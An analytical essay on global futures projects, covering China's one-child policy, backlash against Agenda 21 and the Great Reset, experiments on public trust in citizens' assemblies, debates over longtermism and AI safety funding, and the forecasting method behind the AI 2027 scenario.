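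The two accounts are compatible if Song influenced how strict the policy became. The leaders would almost certainly have limited births without him, but they might have settled for two children with long gaps between them. Whyte and colleagues think such a policy could have reduced fertility further with far less suffering. In 1983 alone, Chinese doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations.

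Ugo Bardi, a chemist and member of the Club of Rome, denies that the Club had any part in this. In The Seneca Effect's *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation*, he reports that the proceedings of the Helsinki congress list no Club members and no presentation devoted to population growth. He also points out that Song extrapolated China's population and did not build anything like World3. This is good evidence against the claim that the Club wrote China's policy, but Olsder remembers meeting Song in Helsinki, and ideas can pass between people without appearing in the proceedings. Bardi is wrong that *A Blueprint for Survival*, which Song cited, had nothing to do with the Club. The *Blueprint* used the MIT team's arguments and described its own movement as complementing the Club's work.

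The Club's circle is therefore partly responsible for the belief that population growth was an emergency and that scientists could calculate the right response. It inspired the Dutch research, and Song borrowed from its literature. But there is no evidence that the Club advised the Chinese government on the policy, and neither the Club nor the MIT team chose the 700 million target, the one-child limit or the methods of enforcement. Olsder believes China would have introduced the policy even if he had never met Song. Bardi thinks Mexico is the only major country whose population policy the Club directly affected, through the economist Víctor Urquidi.

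People who credit or blame the policy for preventing 400 million births also exaggerate its effect. The original study, from the late 1990s, projected the slow fall in the birth rate between 1950 and 1970 forward in a straight line, and estimated that 338 million births were "prevented" from 1970 to 1998. Officials later moved the starting date to 1980, which left out the decade of the steepest fall, and raised the total to 400 million. On the study's projection, China would have had 28.4 births per thousand people in 1998, while sixteen countries with similar birth rates in 1970 but no compulsory programmes averaged 22.

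### Sterilisation in India

Indian officials had already used compulsion to get people sterilised. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in June 1975, jailed opponents and censored the press. State governments then set sterilisation quotas, and officials met them by threatening to withhold people's pay, housing or rations. Doctors sterilised about eight million people in the year from April 1976.

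The historian Matthew Connelly, in *Fatal Misconception* (2008), describes the campaign as part of a worldwide movement for population control. Foundations, aid agencies and UN bodies had for years encouraged poor countries to set targets and pay people to be sterilised. They share responsibility because they supplied money and approval, but Indian politicians chose to use force. The Club of Rome's role is even harder to establish than in China, because India had adopted a national family planning programme in 1952, twenty years before *The Limits to Growth*.

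Gandhi lost the March 1977 election, partly because of anger over the sterilisations, and the number of operations then fell sharply. China held no such election, and its one-child policy lasted about 35 years.

### When advice does harm

Advice from unaccountable experts is most dangerous when the government receiving it is also unaccountable. In Europe, the Sussex group published its criticism of World3 within about a year, and politicians could choose between rival experts. In China, Song had faster computers than the country's demographers, so few people could check his work. Law & Liberty, summarising Greenhalgh, adds that Song seems not to have known how many Western scientists disputed the Club's findings. He did not have to convince the public, and China's leaders could present a political choice as a scientific necessity.

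A government needs less evidence to act on a warning if acting on a false one would do little harm. If planners leave out what families will suffer, that harm looks close to zero, and almost any frightening forecast seems to justify drastic measures. Voters who suffer the harm can force a government to take it into account.

Olsder says he might not have dared to share his work if he had known the consequences. Keeping quiet would probably have achieved little, because the mathematics was already in print. He and Strijbos had stated that they were ignoring social problems, but that didn't help either, since Song could use their equations without the caveat. Researchers who publish a plan for controlling people could do more by including the human costs in their calculations.

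Defenders of expert warnings can reply that people also die when warnings are ignored, as happened in China. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid industrialisation and collective farming. Mao dismissed him and continued the campaign, and the famine it caused killed tens of millions of people by most estimates. Peng had no public mandate to criticise the plan, but he was right not to wait for one.

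A government can use the memory of an ignored warning to justify extreme measures. In August 1979, a Chinese newspaper claimed that criticism of Ma Yinchu, an economist who had advocated birth control in 1957, had led to 300 million extra births. Whyte and colleagues call this claim a myth, because Mao had said much the same as Ma in 1957 and the government resumed its birth control campaigns in the early 1960s. The story appeared while China's leaders were considering the one-child limit, and it made caution look like a repeat of an earlier mistake.

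## Does public participation prevent backlash?

The history of global futures projects does not clearly show that public participation prevents backlash. Supporters of public hearings often hope that people will accept a plan more readily if they, or people like them, helped to shape it. The Brundtland Commission had a United Nations mandate and held hearings on five continents, but its work led to Agenda 21, which a conspiracy movement later fought in town halls and state legislatures. The Club of Rome had no mandate and met heads of government in private, yet its first critics were mainly economists, people on the left and writers from poorer countries, who attacked its assumptions and the likely effects of its advice.

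### Comparing the cases

| Project | Mandate | Procedure | Main opponents, and when | Their grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Limits to Growth* (1972) | None | Private club and a small research team | Economists, the left and writers from poorer countries, from 1971; LaRouche's movement in the 1980s | Weak assumptions and harm to the poor; later, an alleged plan for genocide |
| *Our Common Future* (1987) | UN General Assembly | Hearings in eight countries | Critics of development policy, early 1990s | It made growth respectable again |
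| Agenda 21 (1992) | Governments adopted it, without a vote in the US Senate | Negotiation between governments | Small groups from 1992; the Tea Party and Republicans from about 2011 | Threat to property and sovereignty; an alleged UN plot |
| Sustainable Development Goals (2015) | Governments adopted them | Survey of nearly ten million people | The American government, 2025 | Threat to sovereignty |
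| Great Reset (2020) | None | Private forum | Online activists within days; politicians from November 2020 | Unelected lobbying; an alleged plot behind the pandemic |

Agenda 21 had a mandate and public hearings and still met a backlash, so these do not always prevent one. The hearings may have helped, since nobody knows how people would have reacted if officials had written the whole plan in secret. The case also does not show that openness provokes opposition, because the projects differed in too many other ways. Agenda 21 called on local authorities to act, which *The Limits to Growth* did not. Most of the opposition to Agenda 21 came almost twenty years after Rio, when activists could reach a national audience through cable television and the internet. The list of projects also leaves out plans that caused no controversy, some of which may have avoided it through good consultation.

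The hearings were also only loosely connected to the backlash. The Commission held them for its 1987 report, five years before governments negotiated Agenda 21. The United States, where most of the backlash took place, was not among the eight countries the Commission visited, so the American opponents had not taken part in the hearings. Most of them had probably never heard of the hearings, so the useful question is whether participation by a few people reassures everyone else. Researchers can test this by giving randomly chosen groups different information about the same process.

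### Experiments with climate delegations

Civil society organisations, such as environmental groups, research institutes and business associations, have taken part in the UN's climate negotiations for decades. By 2011 the UN had accredited 1,490 of them as observers. *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?* (Gampfer, 2013) describes three experiments that Gampfer and Thomas Bernauer ran to find out whether the public cares about this involvement. They recruited a large international sample through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

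In one experiment, participants chose five people to represent their country at the next climate conference. Most picked roughly equal numbers from government and civil society. In another experiment, some participants saw a delegation made up only of officials, while others saw one that also included an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association. The two groups gave almost the same ratings for how transparent, representative and effective the negotiations would be.

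The third experiment had a very different result. Participants rated one of these delegations and then learned that its membership would change the following year. Ratings fell dramatically when civil society was about to lose its place and rose substantially when it was about to gain one. People apparently give participation little credit when they have nothing to compare it with, but they notice when somebody adds or removes it. However, participants who see one fact change may guess that the researchers consider it important and adjust their answers to fit.

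*Could More Civil Society Involvement Increase Public Support for Climate Policy-Making?* (Bernauer, Gampfer and colleagues, 2017) tested the same idea with 932 people in China. Including civil society organisations in policy-making, rather than excluding them, improved ratings of transparency by 14% and of representation by 24%. Most participants still did not prefer civil society organisations to government agencies. Few such organisations in China are independent of the government, so the higher ratings do not show that including them would make policy-making more representative.

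People may also value these organisations for what they know. *Civil Society and Global Environmental Governance* (Read, 2022), a master's thesis that partly repeated the delegation study in Germany, found a particularly strong effect on how effective people expected the negotiations to be. This is weaker evidence than the published experiments, but it fits the argument that hearings are useful mainly for the knowledge they bring in.

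Secrecy seems to reduce support more reliably than openness increases it. *Estimating the causal effect of transparency on policy evaluations* reports an experiment on the proposed trade agreement between the European Union and the United States, which had drawn large protests. People thought less of the agreement when they learned that officials had negotiated it behind closed doors, regardless of the outcome.

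*Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations* (Dellmuth, 2019) reports survey experiments in four countries. They suggested that reform can increase trust in international organisations, but trust in global climate institutions depended on people's political beliefs and not on how the institutions worked. This does not necessarily contradict Gampfer's results, because he asked people to rate particular qualities of the negotiations, and someone can agree that a climate conference has become more open and still distrust it.

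### Praise and criticism from leaders

Most people never read a UN report or attend a hearing, so they depend on others to tell them whether a global body deserves confidence. In *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations*, Dellmuth and Tallberg measured how much such messages affect that confidence. In January 2015 they surveyed nearly 10,000 people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. A control group rated its confidence in the UN, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Trade Organization and either the European Union or NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, from 0 to 10. Everyone else read a short statement about each body before rating it.

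Each statement came from a national government, a group of civil society organisations or the international body itself. It was either positive or negative about either the body's democratic procedures or its success in solving problems, which gave twelve versions in all.

On average, praise raised confidence by 0.24 points and criticism lowered it by 0.28. One critical statement would therefore lower an answer of 5 to about 4.7. This is a small change, but it came from a single short message, and politicians repeat their messages. The experiment cannot show whether the effects of repeated messages add up or fade.

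Praise from civil society organisations raised confidence in international bodies by 0.36 points, but the bodies' praise of themselves had no statistically significant effect. If the same holds for private bodies, the World Economic Forum will not win over many doubters by publicising its own good intentions. Statements about a body's procedures affected confidence as much as statements about its results. Learning how a body works can therefore change people's confidence in it, if they trust the source.

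Dellmuth and Tallberg also conclude that criticism has a stronger effect than praise, which would give opponents of global bodies an advantage, but their evidence is thin. In the test they report, people who read praise had more confidence than people who read criticism, but that would be true even if the two effects were equally strong. The difference in strength is less than 0.04 points, and for statements by governments and civil society organisations, praise had the larger effect.

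Backlash against particular projects does not mean the public has turned against international bodies in general. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) found in *Legitimacy Politics* that confidence in these bodies varied between countries and over time but was not in long-term decline. A small movement can cause a great deal of trouble without changing average opinion, as the campaign against Agenda 21 did while most Americans polled knew too little about the plan to judge it.

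### Do outsiders trust citizens' assemblies?

A citizens' assembly is a more demanding form of participation than a hearing. The organisers choose members by lot, usually so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and place of residence. The members hear experts, discuss the question for several days and make recommendations. Political scientists call assemblies and smaller citizens' juries "mini-publics". Almost everyone affected by the decision has no part in the assembly, so it can reduce backlash only if these outsiders trust it.

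Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025), in *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, tested whether people's trust in a real citizens' jury depended on how it was described. In April 2021, 33 Finns met online for three days to judge 14 climate measures that the environment ministry had proposed. The researchers then described the jury in sixteen ways to 2,992 other Finns. Some versions mentioned that university researchers had organised it, that its members resembled the population, or that they had questioned experts. None of these facts made a significant difference to overall trust, although people who read how the organisers had chosen the members thought the jury represented more diverse views.

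Overall trust increased only when people read part of the jury's recommendations, from about 5.2 to 5.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Himmelroos and colleagues write that this explains over half of the variation in trust, but according to the figures in their own analysis, it explains less than 1%. They also chose a recommendation that was easy to like, to make climate-friendly food cheaper without artificially raising other prices. A proposal to tax meat would have been a harder test.

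People outside an assembly may trust it only when it agrees with them, as Himmelroos and colleagues note some earlier research has found. They also want it to have influence. In an experiment with 1,309 people in Ireland, Germann et al. (2022, *Scaling up*) found that an assembly made a decision seem more legitimate mainly when its recommendations were followed. When they were not, it made no difference whether elected politicians or referendum voters had overruled the assembly. Perceived legitimacy rose mostly among people with little trust in politics, who are often the hardest to reach. A later experiment with 1,308 people, reported in Germann's *Mini publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs*, also found that involving an assembly can substantially improve how people judge the decision-making process.

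Trust is much lower in some places. In *Do voters trust deliberative minipublics*, Már and Gastil found that people in three American states were on average unsure about minipublics or leaned towards distrusting them. Poorer people, younger people and people of colour trusted them more. According to Himmelroos and colleagues, Már and Gastil also found that people saw a panel as less legitimate when told it had heard advocates from both sides, which organisers usually consider a sign of fairness.

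Opponents of a policy also rarely change their minds because an assembly has met. Suiter, Saude and McNally (2025), in *Climate change assemblies as spaces for the potential mitigation of climate policy*, told 5,556 people in France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland about an imaginary climate assembly. Before and after, participants rated the claims that climate policies are harmful and that they are ineffective because technology will solve the problem. Belief in the claim about harm did not change significantly. Belief in the claim about technology fell by about 1% of the scale when people read that anyone could watch the assembly and send in questions, but this drop was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

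Organisations that promote participation report larger benefits. *A citizens’ assembly can build trust*, an account by the organisers of a German local assembly, says the wider population trusted it more than they trusted the local council. Involve's *Greater trust* claims that trust in the British government rises from 35% to 45% when people know it made a policy with "people like me". Both organisations have an interest in the result, though this does not make their figures wrong. A more basic problem is that an assembly cannot reassure people who have never heard of it, and Suiter and colleagues cite research in which more than 40% of Germans had not.

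### Three explanations of backlash

If real defects of procedure cause backlash, closed projects should meet more opposition than open ones, critics should point to particular faults, and correcting those faults should calm them. The Dutch planning council fits this explanation well, because a committee designed it mostly in private, and after protests the government chose a more modest body. *Does international pooling of authority affect the perceived legitimacy of global governance?* reports experiments in Germany and the United States that also support the explanation. People there judged international cooperation by the quality of its procedures and results, not by how much authority it involved. Agenda 21 is a poor fit, because it came out of a more open process than *The Limits to Growth* did, and many of its opponents objected to a supposed hidden purpose that no change of procedure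 could disprove.

Backlash may instead come from people whose material interests a proposal threatens. If so, the opponents should be those who stand to lose, and they should organise when the plan is about to affect them. Indian voters turned against Indira Gandhi's government in 1977 partly because officials had forced people to be sterilised. Latin American scientists objected to an end to growth because their countries were still poor. Rosa Koire came to the campaign against Agenda 21 through local zoning disputes. Material interests explain much less about the angry meeting in Missoula over a small membership fee, or about the backlash against the Great Reset, which contained few measures specific enough to threaten anyone's interests.

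If organised political messaging is the main cause of backlash, opposition should grow when campaigners and broadcasters take up the subject, regardless of when the plan was published. The same wording should appear in distant places, and people should divide by political allegiance. The American campaign against Agenda 21 fits all three predictions. It grew when broadcasters took it up, legislators copied model text, and bills against Agenda 21 were more common in conservative states. The Great Reset likewise drew the most attention months after its launch, when the video of Justin Trudeau circulated.

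Messages still need a receptive audience. Tom DeWeese attacked Agenda 21 for years with little success, and Lyndon LaRouche never turned most of the public against the Club of Rome. Dellmuth and Tallberg measured only small effects, so a few speeches probably could not create a movement from nothing. In the American case, some local activists probably joined because of property disputes, the plan's weak democratic mandate gave them a reasonable argument, and broadcasters and party politicians brought them a national audience. Better hearings would have done nothing about the property disputes or the broadcasts, and would have weakened the argument about mandate only a little, because people cannot vote a plan down at a hearing.

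### Participation without acceptance

People can have a claim to take part in a decision even if taking part will not make them any happier with it. Suppose a government plans a dam that will flood a village. The villagers may hate the dam just as much after a hearing, and may use the hearing to organise against it. They should still be able to question the engineers and propose another site, because they will lose their homes. This is one of the main reasons to hold a hearing, so it would be a mistake to cancel it because it would not increase support.

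Public acceptance does not prove that a process was fair. In Gampfer's experiments, ratings rose when people learned that a closed process had been opened to civil society, but including civil society from the start barely raised them. This suggests that a cynical organiser could gain more approval by starting with a closed process and opening it later than by keeping it open throughout. Praise from a trusted organisation can also raise confidence in a body whether or not the body deserves it.

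Governments can misuse citizens' assemblies in a similar way. Himmelroos and colleagues point out that officials may set one up to gain support for a policy they already favour, or adopt only the recommendations that suit them. They also cite the political theorist Cristina Lafont, who argues that the public should not "blindly defer" to an assembly, however carefully its members have studied the question. In her view, democracy requires the wider public to take part in the argument. By that standard, even a well-run and widely accepted assembly would fall short if people trusted it without asking for its reasons.

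Public acceptance matters in practice because a government will struggle to carry out a plan that most people reject. But organisers who hold hearings only to gain acceptance have no reason to continue if surveys show that the hearings don't increase it. They also have little reason to let witnesses change the plan, as long as the public believes that somebody listened.

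## What longtermists and their critics draw from the precedents

Longtermists want governments and donors to give great weight to the interests of people not yet born. A long-term plan may affect these people more than anyone alive today, but they cannot speak at a hearing or sit in a citizens' assembly. Philosophers at Oxford, including Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, did much of the early work. They wrote largely about existential risk, which covers human extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's potential.

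### The argument for putting the future first

Longtermists reason as follows:

1. Many more people may live in the future than are alive now.
2. A person's life matters equally whenever it takes place.
3. Some of what people do now will affect whether future people exist and how well they live.
4. Positively influencing the long-term future is therefore a key moral priority.

The claim that present actions can affect the distant future is the hardest to support, because nobody can trace the effects of most actions for more than a few generations. Longtermists pay close attention to extinction because it is permanent, which makes it the clearest exception.

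They often compare options by expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Greaves and MacAskill listed several estimates of how many people the future might hold, and Vaden Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* reproduces the list in order to attack it. In the lowest estimate, humanity stays on Earth for another million years, with 10 billion lives per century, or 10^14 in all. Suppose a programme costing $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. The expected number of lives saved is:

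10^14 × 10^(−6) = 10^8

If a health charity can save a life for $5,000, it could save 200,000 people with the same $1 billion, so the programme looks 500 times more effective. Different assumptions about the future would change this result completely.

| Assumption | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds fill the Milky Way | 10^45 | 10^39 |
| Humanity lasts a million years on Earth | 10^14 | 100 million |
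| Every century has a one-in-six chance of extinction | 50 billion | 50,000 |
| Only people alive today count | 8 billion | 8,000 |

If the danger never falls below one in six per century, humanity will survive only about five more centuries on average, and the charity is the better choice. The philosopher David Thorstad therefore argues that longtermists who think the present risk is high must also explain why it will drop later. Ord believes it can drop if humanity reaches a state he calls "existential security".

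Whether to count only living people is a moral question, so better forecasts cannot settle it. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, for example, argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of people from being born.

The one-in-a-million reduction in risk is the least certain number. With a million-year future, the programme beats the charity if it lowers the risk by more than two in a billion. No study could distinguish a reduction that small from no effect or a slight increase.

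Very large numbers can also make almost any danger seem worth acting on. Bostrom wrote that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value than saving a billion lives. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) connects this reasoning with "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger who claims to be a wizard offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. Anyone who just multiplies value by probability has to hand over the wallet, even if the stranger is almost certainly lying. Longtermists usually answer that the risks they work on are not tiny, but this answer depends on how accurate their estimates of those risks are.

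### Longtermism and the Club of Rome

Longtermism resembles the earlier global futures projects in that a few authors wrote its main texts, rich donors have paid for much of its research, and its subject is the future of all humanity. Cremer and Kemp criticise the narrow authorship and the private money, but they do not mention the Club of Rome, an obvious precedent for both. They take their historical warnings from emergency laws and nuclear secrecy instead.

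The MIT team drew moral conclusions from the results of a model of population, industry and resources, whereas longtermists start from the moral claim that future people count equally. No data could refute that claim, so longtermists are less exposed to a failed forecast than the MIT team was, but they still need facts about which actions would make the future better.

Longtermists also give probabilities, which *The Limits to Growth* did not. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. A minister can weigh that number against the cost of acting, but it is very hard to check. A century without a catastrophe would be consistent with both a one in six chance and a one in six hundred chance, and a catastrophe might leave nobody to check the estimate.

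Cremer and Kemp add that a number seems scientifically credible whatever its basis. They also point out that journalists often report Ord's figure as the chance of extinction, although it includes other permanent losses. Readers similarly mistook the MIT team's scenarios for forecasts.

### Cremer and Kemp's objections

When they published *Democratising Risk*, Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They wanted more research on global catastrophes, but objected to what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which they thought dominated the field. It combines longtermism with two other views:

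- **Total utilitarianism.** The right action is the one that produces the most well-being in total, so adding happy people to the universe is good in itself.
- **Transhumanism.** It would be valuable for people to become, or give rise to, enhanced or digital beings with longer and happier lives.

Cremer and Kemp think few people hold this combination of beliefs. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, of whom 90% were men. The second survey covers only one association's members, so it cannot show how many other people share some of their views. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual view may be correct, but they argue that when nobody knows which moral theory is right, it is risky to let one small group's theory determine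 which dangers matter.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk gives them a good example. He counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. A billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology would therefore fall into the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, which many people would find absurd.

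Ord tried to avoid the problem by leaving humanity's "potential" open. In his plan, people would first secure themselves against existential risks and only then hold a "Long Reflection" about which future is best. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without some idea of what it is. Their objection is serious when judging a permanent halt in technology, but much weaker for extinction, which rules out nearly every future anyone might want.

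They also fault the field's methods. Its researchers tend to list separate hazards, such as asteroids and engineered diseases, and ask which could kill everyone. Climate scientists also study how exposed and vulnerable people are, and whether the response might do harm. A volcanic eruption too small to threaten humanity directly could still cause a catastrophe if it destroyed infrastructure that many countries depend on.

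Critics also object that fear of extinction could lead to harmful responses. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom considered a world in which some new technology would by default destroy civilisation. One possible remedy was for everyone to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that the police could intervene in time. His defenders can say that he was exploring a hypothetical case. Cremer and Kemp answer that he published the paper in a policy journal with a list of policy implications and promoted it in a popular talk. They fear that governments could use the threat of extinction to justify permanent emergency powers, and cite the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

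In the 2024 revision of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp claim "many historical precedents" for harmful responses of this kind. China's one-child policy, which was not among their 2021 examples, is a closer precedent than the Patriot Act because it involved a calculation about the long term. Song Jian's group left the suffering of families out of that calculation. A longtermist would include it, but it would not change the result if it were weighed against 10^45 future lives.

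Cremer and Kemp reject the reply scholars might make, that they only publish ideas and leave decisions to governments, because the field's members seek political influence and have gained some. A report by the UN Secretary-General referred to existential risks, Prime Minister Boris Johnson cited Ord, and a British think tank passes researchers' advice to the government. The Club of Rome's private meetings with leaders made the same reply difficult for its defenders.

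Cremer and Kemp propose these changes:

- Researchers should study the causes of extinction separately from the question of which future would be best.
- They should state their moral and factual assumptions openly.
- They should use methods from climate science and disaster research.
- The field should recruit people with more varied values and backgrounds.
- Citizens' assemblies should examine its policy recommendations, which should then wait for wider public approval.

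Stating assumptions openly would help, as it did when the Bariloche team stated its goal in advance. The case for assemblies is less certain. Cremer and Kemp mainly claim that diverse groups judge better, not that assemblies will make policies popular, which the experiments on public trust give little reason to expect. They rely partly on mathematical work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which varied groups solve problems better than groups of the best individual solvers. That result holds under particular conditions, and it is unclear whether it applies to questions about the next thousand years, where nobody finds out who was right. Assembly members are also all alive now, so they may put their own interests ahead of those of future people.

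Other critics go further. Émile Torres, a philosopher who once held longtermist views, warns that people who believe humanity must survive to spread beyond Earth could use that goal to justify almost any action. Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, argues that longtermism draws attention away from the political and economic causes of present suffering, which suits the wealthy people who fund it. Her argument makes it important to know who those funders are, though neither critic shows that the risks longtermists describe are unreal.

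### Who pays for the research

The foundation Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, provides most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, which has become a large part of existential risk research. Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, updated in November 2026, the foundation gave $409 million in 2025, about 72% of the total for all the funders listed. The bulletin's forecast for 2026 is $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, or about 54% of the total.

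These shares are rough, because many of the figures are guesses and some money appears twice. The $1 billion is the foundation's budget for all catastrophic risks, although *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post about working there, gives a similar figure for AI grants alone. But Moskovitz also gives through other funds. He is paying for about $29 million of the grants in the 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is paying for about $34 million.

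Nearly half of the expected fall in Coefficient Giving's share comes from one new donor, the OpenAI Foundation, which may give $250 million in 2026. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, one of the companies whose products AI safety researchers study. Funding can therefore become less concentrated and still create a conflict of interest. According to Manifund, when Coefficient Giving invests in AI companies, it normally gives the shares to a malaria charity so that it does not profit from the policies it supports. Aurelio Peccei had a similar aim when he refused to let the Club of Rome handle money.

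A dominant funder can narrow a field without censoring anyone. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the situation to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. Researchers who need grants have good reason to choose subjects that this buyer likes. Coefficient Giving's staff admitted part of this problem in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), where they called their share of the funding "concentrated" and invited other donors to "correct our blind spots". As an example, they wrote that they had been slow to recognise the growing value of technical safety research while a smaller fund was already supporting it.

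### The defence of unelected advocates

Defenders of longtermism can begin by arguing that people are ordinarily free to study a neglected danger without public approval. A group of scientists in Chicago, many of whom had worked on the atomic bomb, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 without a public vote. If they had needed one, they would first have had to persuade the public of the danger, which was the purpose of the magazine.

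Funders use a similar argument for early grants. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes its first AI safety grants, made in 2015, as highly speculative. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a student side project that became a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first group had five fellows, recent groups have had about 100, and the programme reports that over 80% of its former members work in the field. A public vote in 2015 would probably have rejected such spending. These figures show that early money can build a research field, but they don't show whether the field has made anyone safer.

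Defenders also point out that moral minorities have sometimes been right. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who campaigned against slavery in the eighteenth century when few white people in the American colonies agreed with him. The example shows that an unpopular view can be right, but it doesn't show that such views usually are. Herbert Gruhl was also in a minority when he suggested a dictatorship to limit births and consumption. And abolitionists had to persuade parliaments and the public before their view became law.

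The Brundtland Commission spoke for future people in 1987, and governments adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in 2024, so the claim that future people have no advocates besides longtermists is exaggerated. Their advocates also disagree about what would benefit them. The MIT team wanted to stop the growth of population and industry for their sake, while Bostrom worries that they will lose an immense amount if technology stops advancing.

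Longtermists have themselves proposed public institutions to represent future people. In "Longtermist Institutional Reform" (2021), Tyler John and MacAskill suggested government research bodies on the long term, official assessments of how new laws would affect posterity, citizens' assemblies to represent future generations, and eventually a legislative chamber for them. Such bodies would have a mandate from living voters, which private foundations lack, and would meet some of Cremer and Kemp's demands. But a public institution can lose influence, as the Swedish Secretariat for Futures Studies did.

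### Who uses the history

Some writers in the field do look to earlier warnings for lessons. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, tell the story from the atomic bomb onwards, and include the Club of Rome. SJ Beard is a researcher at the Cambridge centre, and Rachel Bronson then headed the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They draw five main lessons:

- People forget that global catastrophes are possible, so somebody has to keep repeating it.
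- Researchers have to speculate and use models, because waiting to observe a disaster would cost too much.
- Scientists should publish their findings and argue for them in public, even when this is controversial.
- They should keep saying that scientific progress carries risks as well as benefits.
- They need closer links with the public, and protest or even civil disobedience may be necessary.

Their main success story is nuclear winter, the hypothesis that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests after a nuclear war. The astronomer Carl Sagan described it in a Sunday magazine in October 1983, before he and his colleagues had published the research in a journal. Beard and Bronson accept that the model was primitive and the publicity controversial, but they think the work was worth doing because it helped build support for arms control. They report that the Soviet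 leader Mikhail Gorbachev called Sagan a major influence. The Club of Rome had also publicised *The Limits to Growth* before the full details of its model were available, though Beard and Bronson do not make this comparison.

They treat failed warnings more leniently than failed reassurances. They describe Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* without saying that the famines he predicted did not happen. The only failed prediction they identify in *The Limits to Growth* is a hopeful one, that nuclear energy might stop the rise in greenhouse gases before it did measurable harm. They do admit that the public's demand for exact answers has led some researchers to make claims that later proved wrong. They also use the Doomsday Clock to track humanity's safety, but the *Bulletin* itself sets the clock, so its movements are not independent evidence that the warnings worked.

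In "Ripples on the Great Sea of Life" (2020), Beard and Torres divided the history of existential risk studies into three waves: a transhumanist one that began with Bostrom, a longtermist one linked to the effective altruism movement, and a third that draws on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Beard and Bronson likewise write that many other approaches have joined the original one. But in 2021, Cremer and Kemp still saw no coherent alternative to the techno-utopian approach, and they treated its transhumanist and longtermist parts as a single body of thought. If the newer approaches keep growing, criticism of Bostrom's values will apply to less and less of the field.

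Both sides have also used *The Limits to Growth* as an example of failure. Max Daniel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, cited it in response to the objection that nobody can predict the distant future. According to Masrani's summary, Daniel replied that planning from supposedly safe short-term predictions also has a terrible record, and gave *The Limits to Growth* and *The Population Bomb* as examples. Masrani agreed that both had failed but drew the opposite lesson. He argued that the books mistook trends, which can stop at any time, for laws of nature, and that longtermists repeat the mistake when they project human population over millions of years.

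*The Limits to Growth* is a poor example for either argument because it was not a short-term prediction and did not assume that growth would continue for ever. Ehrlich's forecast of mass starvation in the 1970s suits both arguments much better.

Masrani also relies on the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because new knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. This is a good reason to distrust any estimate of how many people will ever live. It is a weaker objection to the case for preventing extinction, because we can know that extinction would be permanent without predicting future discoveries.

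## AI-risk forecasts and appeals

Many people who warn about artificial intelligence expect the danger within years, so their case does not depend on counting future generations. The best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with colleagues at the AI Futures Project in April 2025. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its programming in 2027 to speed up its research. Within the year it has superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The story has two endings, depending on what governments do, and in one of them AI kills everyone.

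### How the model turned guesses into dates

The story came with five research appendices. One of the five, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimated when a company would first have a "superhuman coder". Using 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 copies of this AI programmer for every human research engineer it has, and each copy would work 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

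Their simpler method relies on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best public system in March 2025 could do 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, and then had to guess how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. They gave similar weight to two kinds of growth, one in which every doubling takes equally long and one in which each takes 10% less time than the last. In the second case, *n* doublings take this many months:

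4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1

The table shows the results if a year of work is 2,000 hours. The last row is an extreme case for comparison.

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Time if doublings take equally long | Time if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| A trillion years of work | 53 | 238 months | 45 months |

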